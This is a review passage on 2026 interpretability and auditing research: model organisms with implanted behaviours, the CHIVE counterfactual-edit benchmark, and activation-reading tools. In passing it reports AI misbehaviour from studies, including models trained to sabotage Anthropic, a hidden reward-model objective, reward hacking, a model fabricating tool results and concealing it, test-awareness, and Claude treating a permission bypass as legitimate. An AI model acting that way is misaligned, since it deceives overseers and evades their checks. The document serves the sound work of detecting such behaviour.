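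The objection applies to the reward-model objective, since the documents in its first training stage all dealt with errors in reward models. It may also help explain why AuditBench's document-trained models were the easiest to audit. But Minder and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, which the AuditBench tools did not do. The tools' successes therefore can't come from the same method, though narrow training may have helped them in other ways.

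Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. With equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, but some models learned the false facts less well.

### Evidence from 2026

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection on two small open models and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters. They trained each behaviour with seven methods and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

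The versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could identify the behaviour. Building the behaviour into a normal stage of the model's training, instead of adding it afterwards, usually produced one of the versions in which activation oracles and steering had the most difficulty identifying it. The researchers also trained fresh models on the outputs of models that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

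These results support the objection but cast doubt on mixing as a remedy. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Narrow training doesn't always leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. The average activation differences revealed almost nothing about the biases, even when no unrelated data was mixed into the training. One reason may be that these models learned to choose answers to varied medical questions, whereas many of Minder and colleagues' models were trained on thousands of documents about one set of facts.

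Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more a simple tool for turning activations into words tended to improve at helping an agent find the rule. Among the models biased by race, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among the models biased by gender, those with better conversational ability revealed less. These are correlations, so the damage from training may not be the cause, but they suggest that an unrealistic test model can make a tool look worse as well as better.

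Auditors can avoid the problem of artificial training by examining models in which nobody has implanted anything. One of Anthropic's agents found unusual behaviours in Claude Opus 4 before its release, so automated auditing can find behaviours that nobody implanted. However, nobody knows how many the agent missed. Researchers implant behaviours so that they can count how many an audit misses.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran another test with implanted behaviour in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so in that respect this test was easier than finding the reward-model objective.

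*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes creating test models by a process that could plausibly produce the same problem in a real model. Its example is a model that becomes more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for reward in reinforcement learning. If the test model and the real model have similar training histories, their internal representations should be roughly similar too. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that arise earlier in training to be harder to detect, but their experiments changed only one late stage.

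## Testing explanations of thousands of everyday behaviours

Nobody knows the true causes of behaviours that researchers did not implant, but prompt edits can still show what changes them. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the measured effects of such edits to judge explanations. By its standard, a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. "It turns left on grass" meets this standard for the maze agent, because it predicts what the agent does when someone changes the floor.

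Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tests, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
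3. The investigator edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model applies the same question to each. The investigator runs 5 to 15 such experiments.
4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the highly rated investigations.

Because the question stays the same throughout, the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results. An investigation costs about two dollars, so the researchers could run thousands. They don't treat the written explanations as established, since a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Their tests rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

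### A function with misleading names

In one investigation, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain the code for a rain animation. The code contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that takes a random number r from 0 up to but not including 1 and calculates:

floor(r · max) + min

"Floor" means rounding down. If max is 10 and min is 5, the function returns whole numbers from 5 to 14. Gemma described each step correctly, but in 26 of 30 answers it wrongly concluded that the result lies between min and max. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers.

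| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | about 7% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | about 17% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the code | 93% |
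| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The more strongly the names suggest an upper and a lower limit, the more often Gemma makes the error. The error mostly depends on both names together, so changing either one nearly eliminates it. In the whistleblowing experiments, by contrast, either of two cues could sustain the behaviour, so removing one had little effect.

The last row shows why the researchers are right to distrust the written explanations. The investigator listed as refuted the idea that Gemma noticed the bug but avoided mentioning it to seem helpful. Yet asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate. That may be because Gemma checked the code more carefully, but the experiment doesn't refute the idea.

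### Three tools for reading activations

The researchers wrote questions based on up to four experiments from each investigation. Each question describes an edit and asks whether it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits with a measured effect of at least 50 points or at most 15. They also removed questions with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 questions about Gemma, and the correct answer was yes for 682 of them.

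A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main test, read the transcript and the question and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. The predictor chose a part of the transcript and asked the oracle about Gemma's activations there.
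- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words without being asked a question. The predictor chose up to 32 positions in the transcript per call and received a description for each.
- With the sparse autoencoder, the predictor again chose up to 32 positions and received short labels for the most active features.

All three tools had helped in audits of models with implanted behaviours. They could only read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment rather than predicting its result, and one that could steer the model would come close to doing so.

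The natural-language autoencoder is the newest of the three. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into text. The other, the reconstructor R, has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

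L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstruction will be poor unless the text carries information about the activation. But the formula rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. For example, when a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details.

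### Scores with and without the tools

The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edit that mattered receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
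|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and both autoencoders considerably lowered Gemini's score. The researchers varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64. They replaced Gemma with Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and restored the questions they had filtered out. For short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the natural-language autoencoder's description of every position, so it couldn't choose the wrong ones. None of these changes produced an improvement.

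### Why the tools did not help

The tools usually described both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor. The missing information was whether the feature caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for statements of this causal link in 479 questions where the edit did matter. Opus found such statements for only three of the 479 questions (0.6%). Searching every position in the transcripts, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%.

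Weaker clues were more common, appearing in 47% of the questions where the edit mattered but also in 30% of those where it didn't. Combining them with the prediction from the transcript raised AUROC by only 0.001.

The tools did sometimes help. For the random-number function, a description indicated that Gemma was probably representing an integer between min and max, which pointed to those names as the cause. In another case, a description misled the predictor. A user asked, without naming a channel, what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default ended the behaviour. But because xqc is also a famous streamer and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen one from memory and that the default didn't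 matter.

The tools made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged. The predictor may have treated the absence of a causal statement as evidence against a cause, although such statements were almost always absent.

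These tools can find the source of an implanted behaviour more easily than that of an ordinary one. A model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word when nothing in the prompt suggests it, so the word stands out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural-language autoencoders helped agents discover the hidden reward-model objective, even without the training data. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the model is expected to represent anyway, so it stands out less.

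Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses rather than a way to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four of Fraser-Taliente's published cases, including Claude's replies in Russian and its misreported maths result. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for each model and case. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, the result suggests that thinking of the right explanation was not the hard part in these cases.

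An early attempt to improve the tools did not help here, though better tools still might. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 exam questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had caused the error. An improved autoencoder, which also used activations from other layers and earlier positions, did better on most of their tests but not on this one.

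Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. However, the description came from the position of the mark, before Qwen had answered and often before it had read all the options, so information about the mark's influence might appear only later.

### What a reading of a belief implies

Karvonen and colleagues point out important differences between their test and how companies use these tools. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, and a model may have a clearer representation of a more elaborate act, such as writing code to fool a grader. Anyone who can run the model can get the test's answers by making the edits, whereas developers use the tools mainly where they can't check the answer.

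Marks, one of the researchers, expands on this in a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of their summary. He thinks the test is fair and the result is a reason to trust the tools less, but he had expected them to be most useful where prompts are difficult to edit. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it recognises a test. An investigator would want to see whether the model still behaves well in a more realistic scene, but it is hard to build a convincing scene in which a model could kill someone.

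In practice, the tools are also often used to find out what a model believes rather than what an edit would do. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude considered a way around its permissions legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues reply that claims about beliefs often imply causal ones. In this case, the belief is reassuring only if Claude would not have bypassed its permissions without it. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an intervention supports them. They also recommend reporting what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so that others can tell how much the tool added.

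The reply is right about reassurance, but beliefs have other uses. Knowledge separates misalignment from a mistake, whether or not it caused the act, and there is better support for using the tools to detect it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of its activations indicated that the result was fake, while the same method raised a false alarm in only about 1% of cases where Qwen hadn't invented anything. A tool can therefore give evidence of what a model represents without showing what the model would have done otherwise.

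### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model its own transcript and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B this way, on between 36,000 and 41,000 questions each. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one investigated itself, so its training did not depend on a more capable investigator.

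They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In some prompts, users gave an opinion on who was at fault in a personal dispute. In others, exam questions came with cues such as a professor's opinion. In every case, the model had given the answer the hint suggested, and it had to say whether removing the hint would change that answer. Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same question about each.

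| Who answered | Disputes: "yes" when the hint mattered / when it didn't | Exam questions: "yes" when the hint mattered / when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
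| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered yes and the larger one almost always answered no, so their answers gave little information about what had influenced them. Both improved after training, but the larger model still missed most of the hints that mattered. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

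On new CHIVE questions, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. When the researchers restored the questions they had filtered out, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus. So, at least for these two models, an outside reader had missed some of what could be predicted without running the edits.

The models may have learned what they tend to do rather than how to observe their own processing. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and then both on identical data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had earlier found such an advantage with the same two models in a test with hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

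Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had affected its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new CHIVE questions, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong.

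Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the same standard to 18 models without this training, using 7,000 altered questions from health, business and ethics datasets. They found that the models' explanations did help another model predict the models' answers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since Mayne's models explained classifications based on structured data, whereas CHIVE's explained mistakes and odd choices in open-ended conversations.
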